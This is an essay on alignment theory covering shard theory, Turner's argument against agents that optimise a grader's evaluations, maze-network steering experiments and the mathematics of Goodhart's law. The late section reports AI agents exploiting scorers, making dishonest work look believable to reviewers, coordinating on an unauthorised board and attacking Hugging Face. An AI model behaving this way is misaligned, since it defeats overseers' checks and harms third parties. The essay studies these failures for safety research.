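Turner's most detailed example of a shard is a liking for candy, and he gives three of the rules that might make it up:

- If the thing at the centre of vision looks like candy, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, the sugar level is below 6 and the plan now taking shape could lead to candy, tell the planner to make getting candy a subgoal.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

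He imagines a few thousand such rules, formed by tens of thousands of rewards over a lifetime. The second rule matters most for the dispute with Millidge because it leaves the task of working out how to get candy to a general planner. That planner can use the world model to compare routes to the shop, just as the delivery robot compares routes to room 12. Shards can therefore use planning over a world model, which is why Turner could tell Millidge that he was not arguing against such planning.

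Shard theory denies that an agent must use one fixed formula to score all its plans. The delivery robot's formula gives every ten-move plan a number at every moment. But the candy lover sets candy as a subgoal only when hungry and short of sugar, and after a large meal, perhaps no part of their mind rates plans by how much candy they yield.

Turner also argues that a shard can survive a lot of damage. If someone deleted the salivation rule, lowered its hunger threshold to 14 or made it respond to "sweets" instead of "candy", the person would still value candy. But if someone replaced the concept of candy with that of a flower, the person might eat flowers when hungry. Turner concludes from examples like this that values need not be exact, and he also claims that they need not withstand a hard search for plans that exploit them.

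### Reflexes, subagents and utility functions

The salivation rule is close to a reflex. A whole shard can also respond to things the agent only predicts, and it can set goals for a planner. Shards are learned, whereas some reflexes are innate.

Researchers usually take a subagent to have its own goals and some ability to pursue them. By default, a shard does no planning or search of its own, but influences a planner it shares with other shards, in ways learned through reinforcement. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. Turner also guessed that even the most advanced shards would not have private world models, though he called himself fairly ignorant about such cases. One commenter was unconvinced, because people remember different things in different moods, which suggested that each shard might in effect have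 its own world model. Another commenter, who had written about subagents, said his model already included "habitual" ones that mostly carry out learned strategies, so the distinction between shards and subagents is partly a matter of terminology.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so an agent can use it to compare any two, whereas a shard may have no influence on the decision in most situations. This contrast concerns what the agent computes. An observer can describe any policy, even a set of reflexes, with a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it in fact does and 0 to all others. The existence of such a function does not mean that the agent uses it to choose.

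This is why Turner claims that "maximising" a value is a type error. In programming, a type error happens when code applies an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. A candy shard takes in a situation and pushes the agent's thoughts and actions in some direction. It does not have to rank its own outputs, so there may be no quantity to maximise. Someone could still choose a quantity, such as how fast the shard's output neurons fire, and search for whatever maximises it. Turner expects the search to find an input that fools the shard rather than a future full of candy. He admits that the complaint is pedantic when people say "maximise my values" and just mean doing very well by what they care about.

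The argument shows that an agent can value candy without containing a number that a powerful search could safely maximise. But it does not show that shards never produce numbers. In the bidding formula, every shard gives a number to every action available at that moment, and the totals rank the actions. Turner's sketch of a planning agent also uses a shard to compare whole plans.

### A planner that improves one plan at a time

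The sketch is an appendix to Turner's essay about a child who cares about working hard and another who cares about his mother's evaluation of his work. It concerns an AI that values diamonds. Alignment researchers often use diamonds as a test case because they are relatively easy to define.

The agent begins with the plan of doing nothing. Its world model predicts what would follow, and its diamond shard evaluates the prediction. A generative model then proposes five changes to the plan, and the agent considers them one at a time. It adopts the first change for which

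$$D\big(\hat{c}(p')\big) > D\big(\hat{c}(p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the current plan, $p'$ is the changed plan, $\hat{c}$ is the world model's prediction of the consequences, and $D$ is the diamond shard's evaluation. It then asks for changes to the new plan. When none of the five proposals is an improvement, it carries out the plan it has. That plan may include another kind of search, such as research into better ways of making diamonds.

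For example, suppose the current plan should yield 10 diamonds and the five proposals would yield 8, 12, 40, 5 and 11. The agent adopts the plan worth 12 and never evaluates the one worth 40. Argmax search would have chosen the plan worth 40, or a better one if any other available plan had a higher yield.

Turner calls the code preliminary and says it leaves a lot out. There is also a mistake in one line, which predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one. As written, the code would never count a change as an improvement, and the agent would carry out its original plan of doing nothing.

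Even with the slip corrected, $D$ is a score for plans. The score is fixed because the sketch has only one shard, which is always active. The code therefore leaves out the dependence on hunger that made the candy shard unlike a utility function.

The agent still uses its score differently from an argmax planner. It considers a few proposals from a model that has presumably learned what sensible plans look like, and it stops at the first improvement. Turner says that shards grade and modify plans, including plans about what to think about next, but do not search for the plan with the highest grade. That is a fair description of one round, but over thousands of rounds the procedure climbs towards higher values of $D$, and a more inventive generative model would let it climb further. In this respect, it differs from Millidge's planner only in degree. A more important difference is that the agent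 can treat "run a very wide search" as another plan, predict the outcome, and reject the plan if that outcome includes few diamonds.

### The maze experiments

The main experimental evidence for shard-like values comes from a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes an image of the maze as input and chooses a direction at each step, without a search algorithm. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right, and the network received a reward of 10 for reaching it. When the cheese was elsewhere in later tests, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

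In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether the network would pursue the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path. A planner that counted steps would have no reason to use straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese.

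They then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of values, and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mostly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

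Changing just one of the 32,768 values in this layer often sent the network to a chosen spot instead of the real cheese. The researchers measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each move on the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The network was harder to steer towards targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

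The researchers could also weaken the cheese goal and strengthen the corner goal. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity, which made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding a similar pattern for the corner made it more likely to go there. Doing both at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the two goals somewhat separately. But adding the cheese pattern did not make it seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern did not make it avoid the corner. This is evidence against each goal having a simple control that can both strengthen and weaken it.

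Turner later cited the study as evidence that real systems develop several situational shards. It shows that one trained network can pursue different things in different situations, and that researchers can partly redirect it without retraining. It is weaker evidence for the rest of shard theory. A single score that gave credit for both the cheese and the corner, but less for distant targets, would also favour the cheese when it was close. However, the result about straight-line distance is hard to explain with a sensible score of that kind. The study also did not identify a planner inside the network, so it does not test the claim that shards steer one.

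Little direct testing seems to have followed. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the values that language models express on their own with those they express when prompted to. Amplifying certain neurons made the models express particular values more strongly, and neurons involved in both kinds of expression often had the larger effect. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examines how the values represented inside language-model agents relate to what the agents do. Its experiments, set in a grid world and a simulated shop, measured the models' internal activity before they had written anything. Both studies used language models that had already been trained, so they could not show how reward builds a motive tied to particular situations. The Sokoban agent comes closer in one respect, because competing paths inside it suppress each other without any known score for each plan,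 but nobody has divided its behaviour into shards.

### How shards combine

Shard theory begins with simple rules like the baby's and ends, in its more ambitious versions, with shards that understand one another and bargain. Critics have asked how the first could develop into the second. One complained that the theory had reproduced the original mystery inside the head, because researchers already expected AI to start as crude heuristics and end as a rational agent, but did not know how this would happen. Another said that shard theory was hardly a theory, since many machine-learning researchers already assume that networks are sets of heuristics. This critic thought that its advocates were so keen to reject the idea of a single maximiser that they neglected how one might emerge. For example, a person's ordinary concern for others can grow into a utilitarian outlook that governs every decision.

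Turner replied to the first critic that the gap was smaller than the critic claimed but still substantial, and that he was working on pseudocode for how a shard-based agent would plan while reflecting on itself. He later said he had got stuck and burned out before getting beyond the introductory material, and had turned to experiments instead.

Suppose an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, and its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs when it should be working. It could have more of both if it stopped daydreaming. Turner expects that such an agent, given enough time and the ability to modify itself, would adopt a more coherent decision procedure, and he thinks many shard-based minds would eventually maximise expected utility. Shard theorists describe this as a values handshake, a bargain that divides the future among the shards roughly according to their chances of winning an open conflict.

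If that is right, an AI that starts without a fixed score over all plans, as shard theory describes, may still end up with one. Turner answers that the AI's shards would guide its choice of utility function, leading it to reject one whose foreseeable results conflicted with them. A questioner pointed out that the shards may not be sophisticated enough to guide that choice well, and that competition with other AI systems could force the AI to choose before it was ready. The result might also suit the AI's shards but be bad for people.

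Turner made a similar argument about diamonds in a reply to *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critique by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. An agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result would not adopt a utility function that produces none, so Turner expects it to settle on making many diamonds. This argument seems right, but it assumes that the diamond shard is already strong when the bargaining starts. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner says he is not trying to build a diamond maximiser, because he thinks getting an agent to settle on a single quantity after reflection is extremely hard and unnatural. He expects other values to survive alongside the diamonds, but has no worked-out account of how much weight each would get.

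## Agents motivated by evaluations of their plans

Whatever mixture of values a shard-based agent ends up with, Turner wants those values to concern things in the world, such as diamonds. Some alignment proposals aim at a different motive. They combine an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which evaluates them. To get diamonds, the designers would build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and then train the actor to look for plans that the grader rates highly. Turner (2022), in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, calls this grader-optimisation. He argues that it fails even when the training works exactly as intended, because the resulting actor wants

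$$p^* = \underset{p}{\arg\max}\; G(p)$$

where $p$ is a plan and $G(p)$ is the grader's evaluation of it. The actor has a reason to make diamonds only while diamond-making plans get the best ratings. If a plan that makes no diamonds gets a better rating, the actor prefers it.

In December 2022 Turner clarified that by "grader-optimiser" he means an agent that pursues mainly or only the grader's output. Some readers had taken the term to cover any agent that evaluates its plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimiser. He would be one if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as most fun. He would then accept a dull day if considering it tricked him into giving it a high rating.

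### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner explains the difference with a parable about a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care intensely about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which produces "evaluation-child", or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces "value-child".

Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. For each plan he thinks of, the model predicts the consequences, rates them for hard work and for good behaviour, and adds the two ratings. He follows the plan with the highest total. Value-child drops a plan if his world model predicts that he won't be working hard.

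At first the two boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher when they put her son near the teacher. He starts to spend a little less time on his work and a little more near the gym teacher. When he is much smarter, he studies his model of his mother as a programmer would study code. He finds that if he draws certain symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Since he wants the highest rating, he has no reason to prefer his homework.

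Value-child also gets cleverer, and uses some of his intelligence to stop his values from drifting. Turner accepts that value-child can make serious mistakes about which plans involve hard work. But unlike evaluation-child, value-child is not looking for plans that would cause such mistakes.

Some commenters doubted that a mind like value-child's could exist, so Turner described value-child's first day at school. The child's friends greet him and start talking about the video game Fortnite. His world model predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about the game during maths. His hard-work shard responds to that prediction, and his planner adopts the subgoal of leaving the conversation. He asks a boy called Steven about the third homework problem and walks off.

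Value-child has planned over a world model and judged the futures it predicted, much as Millidge says a capable agent sometimes must. He would also rate his plan highly if asked. Turner considers that high rating a side effect of value-child's thinking, whereas evaluation-child thinks in order to get a high rating.

### What the definition excludes

Grader-optimisation concerns what the trained agent wants, so a designer can use a grader in training without producing a grader-optimiser. For example, Turner does not object to rewarding a robot whenever it touches a diamond, since the robot may come to want diamonds. He avoided the usual word "critic" because reinforcement-learning researchers use it for networks that evaluate an agent during training.

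The agent also does not have to interfere with a physical grader. Turner gives the example of grading a plan by how highly Albert Einstein would rate it if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so an agent cannot bribe or deceive him, but it could still search for a plan that would have fooled him.

Comparing a few plans by gut feeling doesn't count either. A person who does this relies on evaluations throughout, and may even ask herself what would make her feel better about a plan, but she isn't trying to feel as good as possible about one. A commenter on Turner's argument disagreed. He said that people choose plans more or less by optimising the output of a grader, and doubted that a generally intelligent AI could work otherwise. Turner replied that if someone searched every possible plan for the one that most strongly activated a person's values, the result would probably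 be rubbish, such as twitching on the floor.

That reply shows that people do not search exhaustively, but it does not establish what they want. A person could care only about feeling good about her plans and still never think of twitching on the floor, because her imagination is limited. Better evidence for Turner's view is that most people lose interest in a plan when they learn that it appeals to them only because they misjudged it.

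### Dewey's observation-utility maximiser

Before Turner, researchers had worried about agents that tamper with their own scoring, and Daniel Dewey proposed a remedy. Turner quotes an explanation of it by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. It begins with an agent that receives its reward from a box and plans to maximise the reward it will receive:

$$\underset{p}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \textstyle\sum_t R_t(s_t) \mid p \,\right]$$

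$R_t$ is whatever function the box is running at time $t$, and $s_t$ is the state at that time. Suppose the delivery robot could reach the box in two moves and set it to award 1,000 points for every later move. Over ten moves, this plan would earn $-2 + 8 \times 1{,}000 = 7{,}998$ points, while a delivery in six moves would earn 14, so the robot would alter the box.

Dewey's agent uses the function that the box contains now, $R_0$, to judge every future it considers:

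$$\underset{p}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \textstyle\sum_t R_0(s_t) \mid p \,\right]$$

The tampering plan scores −10 under the present function because it takes ten moves and delivers nothing, so the robot delivers the parcel. Dewey called such an agent an observation-utility maximiser, because it applies its utility function to the observations it expects to make. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend a closely related principle, current-RF (reward function) optimisation, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*.

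Turner thinks this doesn't solve his problem, because evaluation-child already works the way Dewey proposes. The boy judges every future with his present model of his mother, so he would gain nothing by altering it. The unaltered model gives the blackboard plan a score of 10 million. The delivery robot would have the same problem if $R_0$ were the manager's rating network, which overrates barcode scans. Dewey removed the incentive to change the score, but not the incentive to find whatever the existing score overrates.

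It is less clear whether Dewey's agent is itself a grader-optimiser. A plan's evaluation usually combines a prediction with a judgement:

$$G(p) = U\big(\hat{c}(p)\big)$$

where $\hat{c}(p)$ is the predicted outcome and $U$ scores outcomes. One commenter pointed out that an agent might accept $U$ as correct and want outcomes that $U$ would score highly once they had really happened. Such an agent wants its predictions to be accurate, and abandons a plan on learning that the prediction was too rosy. A grader-optimiser wants $G(p)$ itself to be high, so an error in the prediction suits it as well as an error in the judgement does. By this test, an agent devoted to a badly chosen $U$ need not be a grader-optimiser, though it may be just as dangerous. The formula for choosing a plan cannot show which of the two motives an agent has, since both agents may compute the same number when they compare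 plans.

### Bill's diamonds and other hard cases

Turner gives his readers a short quiz about a man called Bill. In one scene, Bill finds his workshop windows smashed and his diamonds missing. Time is short, so he decides not to consider how best to think, because he would probably lose diamonds by delaying. He thinks of calling the police, then spends a few more seconds on other ideas, since he has lost diamonds before by committing too early. Turner answers that Bill is not a grader-optimiser. Bill evaluates plans, and even ways of thinking about plans, but he does all of this to get the diamonds back.

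In the other scene, Bill is alone on his bed and wants only to believe that he has acquired real diamonds. He doesn't care how. As a boy he could fool himself by imagining a plan that ended with lots of diamonds, and he has since studied psychology and neuroscience to fool himself better. Turner calls this Bill a grader-optimiser, but admits that the story doesn't specify exactly what Bill is maximising. It might be a judgement Bill will actually make later, or an abstract standard for whether he has found a promising plan.

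These cases are easy because Turner tells the reader what Bill wants. It is harder to judge his sketch of a diamond-making planner, which adopts a change only if the diamond shard's evaluation goes up. A critic asked why this was not optimising the output of a grader, and Turner later wrote that he and the critic seemed to agree that it was not. If they are right, the difference must lie in how the agent proposes changes, because a grader-optimiser could compare scores in the same way. A proposer that looks for ways to make diamonds gives the shard real diamond-making plans to evaluate, but one that has learned what the shard rates highly will offer plans that exploit its evaluations. Turner's code does not specify which proposer the agent has.

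Another objection was that the argument proves too much. Suppose a grader gives 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. An agent that maximises this grader's output will sit and chew, as its designers intended. Turner agreed that nothing goes wrong here, because the grader only checks whether a plan is on a list, so it can't be fooled. The agent still meets his definition, so grader-optimisation is not always harmful. He narrowed his claim to tasks where the designers could not have written the plan themselves. For those tasks, he says, nobody knows how to build an agent that searches over all real-world plans for the best-scoring one and does what its designers wanted.

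The task can be as easy to define as picking five flowers, which is Turner's example. An agent that pursues a person's evaluation of whether it has picked them can still succeed through plans that have nothing to do with flowers.

The problem is also mild when an agent has very few actions to choose from. If the delivery robot asks an overseer to rate its four possible moves and takes the one with the highest rating, the overseer has only four chances to be fooled at each step, compared with 1,048,576 if the robot submits whole ten-step plans. Turner's warning applies to agents whose single actions can take many forms, such as writing three paragraphs of English. With 300 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10^{1200}$ possible texts. Nearly all are nonsense, but a capable agent could search the rest for one that misleads its reader.

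### The proposals Turner rejects

Turner concludes that designers should give up every scheme that motivates an agent to get high outputs from a grader. One such scheme is Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. Christiano expected any failure to be mild. If the agent were cleverer than its overseer expected, it couldn't use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans, and the designers could correct this by trial and error. Turner instead expects a clever agent with a wide range of possible actions to use the spare intelligence to find ones that fool the overseer.

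Approval-based amplification tries to keep the overseer more capable than the agent. A person works with several copies of the current AI, and together they judge actions better than the person could alone. The designers train a new agent on the group's approval, then use copies of that agent to strengthen the overseer for the next round. Turner rejects this approach only if the trained agent's final aim is to be rated highly by the group. In the discussion under *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, he grants that amplification may well produce agents that end up caring about something else.

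*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, makes a similar distinction. According to the paper, a "helper", such as an AI that supervises another one, is more open to exploitation when the main system is trained to satisfy the helper's signal. The risk is lower when the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper is a tool that inspects a network for hidden objectives. The paper also suggests that iterated amplification might, at best, let designers control the optimisation so that it avoids inputs that could fool the helper. This is a reason not to reject amplification outright, though it concerns pressure during training more than the finished agent's motives.

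Indirect normativity means specifying an AI's goal by pointing to a process that would work out what is good, instead of describing the good directly. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Turner objects to an AI that estimates how highly a simulation of this idealised humanity would rate each plan and then pursues a high rating. His objection doesn't cover an AI that computes which program wise and altruistic designers would recommend, runs that program and shuts itself off. This design doesn't involve pursuing anybody's evaluations, though Turner gives it almost no chance of working in time.

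He applies the same objection to some uses of eliciting latent knowledge, a research programme that tries to train a "reporter" to state honestly what another AI system knows. For example, the reporter might have to say whether a diamond is still in a room. An agent whose goal is to get a yes from the reporter can look for plans that make it answer yes even though the diamond is gone.

Each of these proposals could work if the grader were good enough, and Turner accepts that perfectly robust graders exist in principle. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, given without a calculation. He also thinks that trying is unwise regardless of the odds, because designers would be making one part of a system try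 to fool another part, and would then have to work to defend the second part.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano complained that Turner switched between two kinds of grader. The first is something in the world, such as a person who reads reports, which the agent's actions can deceive, threaten or replace. The second is a procedure inside the agent that picks the best of the plans it imagines. Christiano accepted that the internal procedure might overrate some imagined plans, but he saw no reason to expect this to be more likely in an open-ended setting or to lead to dangerous actions.

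Turner replied that none of his arguments depended on there being a grader in the world, and he edited the essay to make this clearer. He said that more can happen in open-ended settings and that the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. He thought it much harder to construct a position in the computer game Dota 2 that manipulates a human judge into giving an absurdly high rating than to construct such a situation in real life, where the manipulation can draw on the judge's insecurities and memories.

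This answers only the part of the objection about open-endedness. It does not explain why a plan that fools an internal grader would be dangerous. Evaluation-child's blackboard trick, for example, would harm nobody. Turner argues in a footnote to the parable that such plans could be dangerous. The boy may need fewer steps to write and release a powerful AI that persuades his model of his mother than to work out the persuasion and carry it out himself. If so, far more of the top-rated plans would include releasing such an AI.

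The footnote's point depends on how the grader works. A model of a mother that simulates the released AI's arguments in detail might rate the plan highly because of them. A grader that only counts diamonds in the predicted final state doesn't process arguments, so it can't lead to disaster in this way, although it can still miscount. Christiano's point therefore retains some force, because how dangerous the errors are depends on what the grader can simulate, which Turner's general definition doesn't specify.

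### Do trained agents pursue their scores?

Developers could create a grader-optimiser unintentionally, because they train agents on scores and the agents could become motivated by the scores themselves. In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argued that training on scores does not automatically produce this motivation. Later that year, in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, he went further and wrote that he thought developers would "thankfully" not get grader-optimisers.

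Since then, capable models have often taken into account how they are scored. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that recent models had raised their scores on its tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring. METR's later work suggests that this has continued. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary of a METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The summary also describes an agent that reasoned about human reviewers while adjusting its results to make a dishonest solution look believable.

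In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found after six days at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators inferred that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they spent days working together to get the scorer to accept solutions that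 were not genuine.

These agents evidently cared about the scorer's verdict, but perhaps as a means to something else. An agent that wants to complete its assigned task may treat acceptance by the scorer as the definition of completing it. Another might want approval from its developers, or might have a learned habit of making checks pass, with no further goal. All of these agents would study the scorer, as would an agent that wanted a high score for its own sake. To tell them apart, an experimenter could tell the agents that the scorer was faulty and that people would judge the work another way. An agent that wanted to complete the task would then lose interest in the scorer, while one that wanted the score itself would still care about it.

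The agents' records are an imperfect guide to their motives. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the transcripts don't always show what an agent thought or did. The agents also didn't all behave the same way. A comment on the forum copy of the investigation quotes one that noticed the attack, called it malicious and decided not to take part. That agent would have had little reason to refuse if the score had been its main aim.

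How training contributed is also unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions that METR wants outside investigators to be able to answer after such incidents, including whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, that would fit Turner's account of reward, which does not require the agents to have come to want reward.

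This evidence does not refute Turner's narrower claim that reward does not automatically become an agent's goal, but it makes his prediction that developers will not get grader-optimisers seem much less likely to be right. Observed behaviour now supports LawrenceC's argument that training on many kinds of task selects for attention to the score, although it has not yet been shown that the score is an agent's final aim.

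Even an agent that wanted ExploitGym's score above everything else would need accurate predictions to change what a real scorer does. Unlike evaluation-child, it would therefore drop a plan on discovering that the plan only seemed likely to work. It would treat its own plans as value-child does, but with the score as its goal instead of hard work. Turner's definition allows for this, since he describes people as grader-optimisers relative to a particular grader. The agents in the incident may have been grader-optimisers relative to the evaluation's scorer, but nothing reported about them suggests that they wanted high ratings from their own judgement of plans.

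## Why searching many plans selects errors in the score

Evaluation-child looks for plans that his model of his mother overrates, because he wants the high rating. An agent without that goal can also choose overrated plans. If it compares many plans by an imperfect score and picks the highest, any error that raises a plan's score makes that plan more likely to be chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the resulting disappointment can be large. Turner bases much of his case against grader-optimisation on this effect. He argues that the more plans an agent compares, the more strongly it selects for errors in its own evaluations.

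### The winning plan is usually overrated

Suppose an agent compares $n$ plans. Plan $i$ has a true value $v_i$ and a score $s_i = v_i + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ averages zero. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest score and $j$ the plan that is really best. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[s_{i^*}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[s_j] \;=\; v_j \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_{i^*}]$$

The first step holds because the winning score is at least as high as the score of plan $j$. The second holds because errors average zero, and the third because no plan is better than the best one. So even though each plan's score is right on average, the score of the plan the agent picks is on average at least as high as that plan's true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which plan wins.

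In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score averages 0.85, all of it error. The average disappointment, meaning the winner's score minus its true value, shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart, where the original paper had 0.22. At that separation, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are 3 apart, the average disappointment is 0.07.

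Disappointment is different from doing badly, which is easiest to see when true values vary too. Let the true value and the error of each plan be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A plan with score $s$ then has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of true value and error. The best of 10 plans has an expected score of about 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. The best of 1,000 has about 4.58 and 2.29. The disappointment has roughly doubled, from 1.09 to 2.29, and so has the true value. An agent in this position should accept every chance to look at more plans. It could avoid disappointment by halving all its scores, which is the kind of Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, but it would still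 pick the same plan.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The example depends on large errors being extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are less rare, because the probability of an error above $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Financial returns are a familiar example. Suppose the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also averages zero but has heavy tails, while true values stay normal. For high scores the expected true value is now approximately

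$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] \approx \frac{4}{s}$$

so a higher score is a worse sign.

| Plans compared | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's score, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 140 | 0.03 |

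With heavy-tailed errors, the chosen plan's true value peaks at nearly 0.9 when the agent compares about 20 plans, then falls back towards the average of 0. A plan that scores 14 is far more likely to be an ordinary plan with an error of about 14, which happens occasionally, than a plan 14 standard deviations better than average, which practically never happens. The search therefore selects ordinary plans with huge errors. The larger variance of these errors (3, compared with 1 in the first example) does not cause the decline. With normal errors of variance 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would still have a true value of 1.62, and further search would still improve it.

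Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out general conditions for the two outcomes. They model optimisation as keeping only the plans whose score exceeds a threshold $t$ and then raising the threshold. They show that

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[v \mid v + e \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[v]$$

if true value and error are independent, the errors are subexponential, and the tail of the errors is heavier than the tail of the true values by more than a linear factor. "Subexponential" is slightly stronger than "heavy-tailed". It means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it. In the opposite case, where the tail of the errors falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises. For tails that shrink like $\exp(-x^c)$,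 the change comes at $c = 1$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure.

The bad case is usually called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reports that the economist Charles Goodhart's original version was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for the purpose of control. The paper distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. Thomas and Kwa study the regressional one, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise.

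Their word "catastrophic" can mislead, because it means only that extreme selection achieves nothing. One reader objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that for a very powerful system even a random plan might be disastrous. But as long as errors are independent of true value, selection cannot make the expected result worse than average. For the result to be reliably terrible, the errors must be related to how bad the plans are.

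They often will be. One commenter on the post gave the example of judging happiness by counting smiling faces. Smiles are good evidence of happiness in ordinary situations, but not in a world with more smiling dolls than people. Pushing the count to an extreme therefore leads to situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, and in the discussion, Thomas and Kwa's side thought it was more important overall than the mechanism they had modelled.

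The reassuring half of the theorem can also fail when errors depend on true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the paper that grew out of the post, describes a score whose errors are normal with variance 4 for plans with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all other plans. The score is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed, but extreme selection does not produce the unlimited value that it would if every plan had normal errors with variance 4. Making the score more accurate for the best plans makes the outcome worse, because only mediocre plans can then benefit from a lucky error. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0. It should be 1, since plans with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but the value is bounded either way.

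### How much of the plan space the search reaches

Turner makes a stronger claim than Smith and Winkler. He says that an agent that considers every plan in a rich space and takes the highest-scoring one will choose a plan that tricks its grader. One of his examples is a grader consisting of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce. He argues that at least one of all the possible long sequences of actions would impair every one of these humans and make them report a huge number.

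For a search of this kind the tails of the errors no longer matter, because a complete search finds the most overrated plan however rare it is. Let $B$ be the set of plans that fool the grader and $A$ the set of all the others. The agent picks a plan that fools the grader exactly when

$$\max_{p \in B} G(p) > \max_{p \in A} G(p)$$

where $G(p)$ is the grader's evaluation. Rarity protects only a limited search. If one plan in a billion fools the grader, an agent that samples 1,000 plans at random has about one chance in a million of meeting such a plan. The delivery robot has about 1.1 trillion plans of twenty steps, and if it examined them all it would meet about 1,100 that fool the grader.

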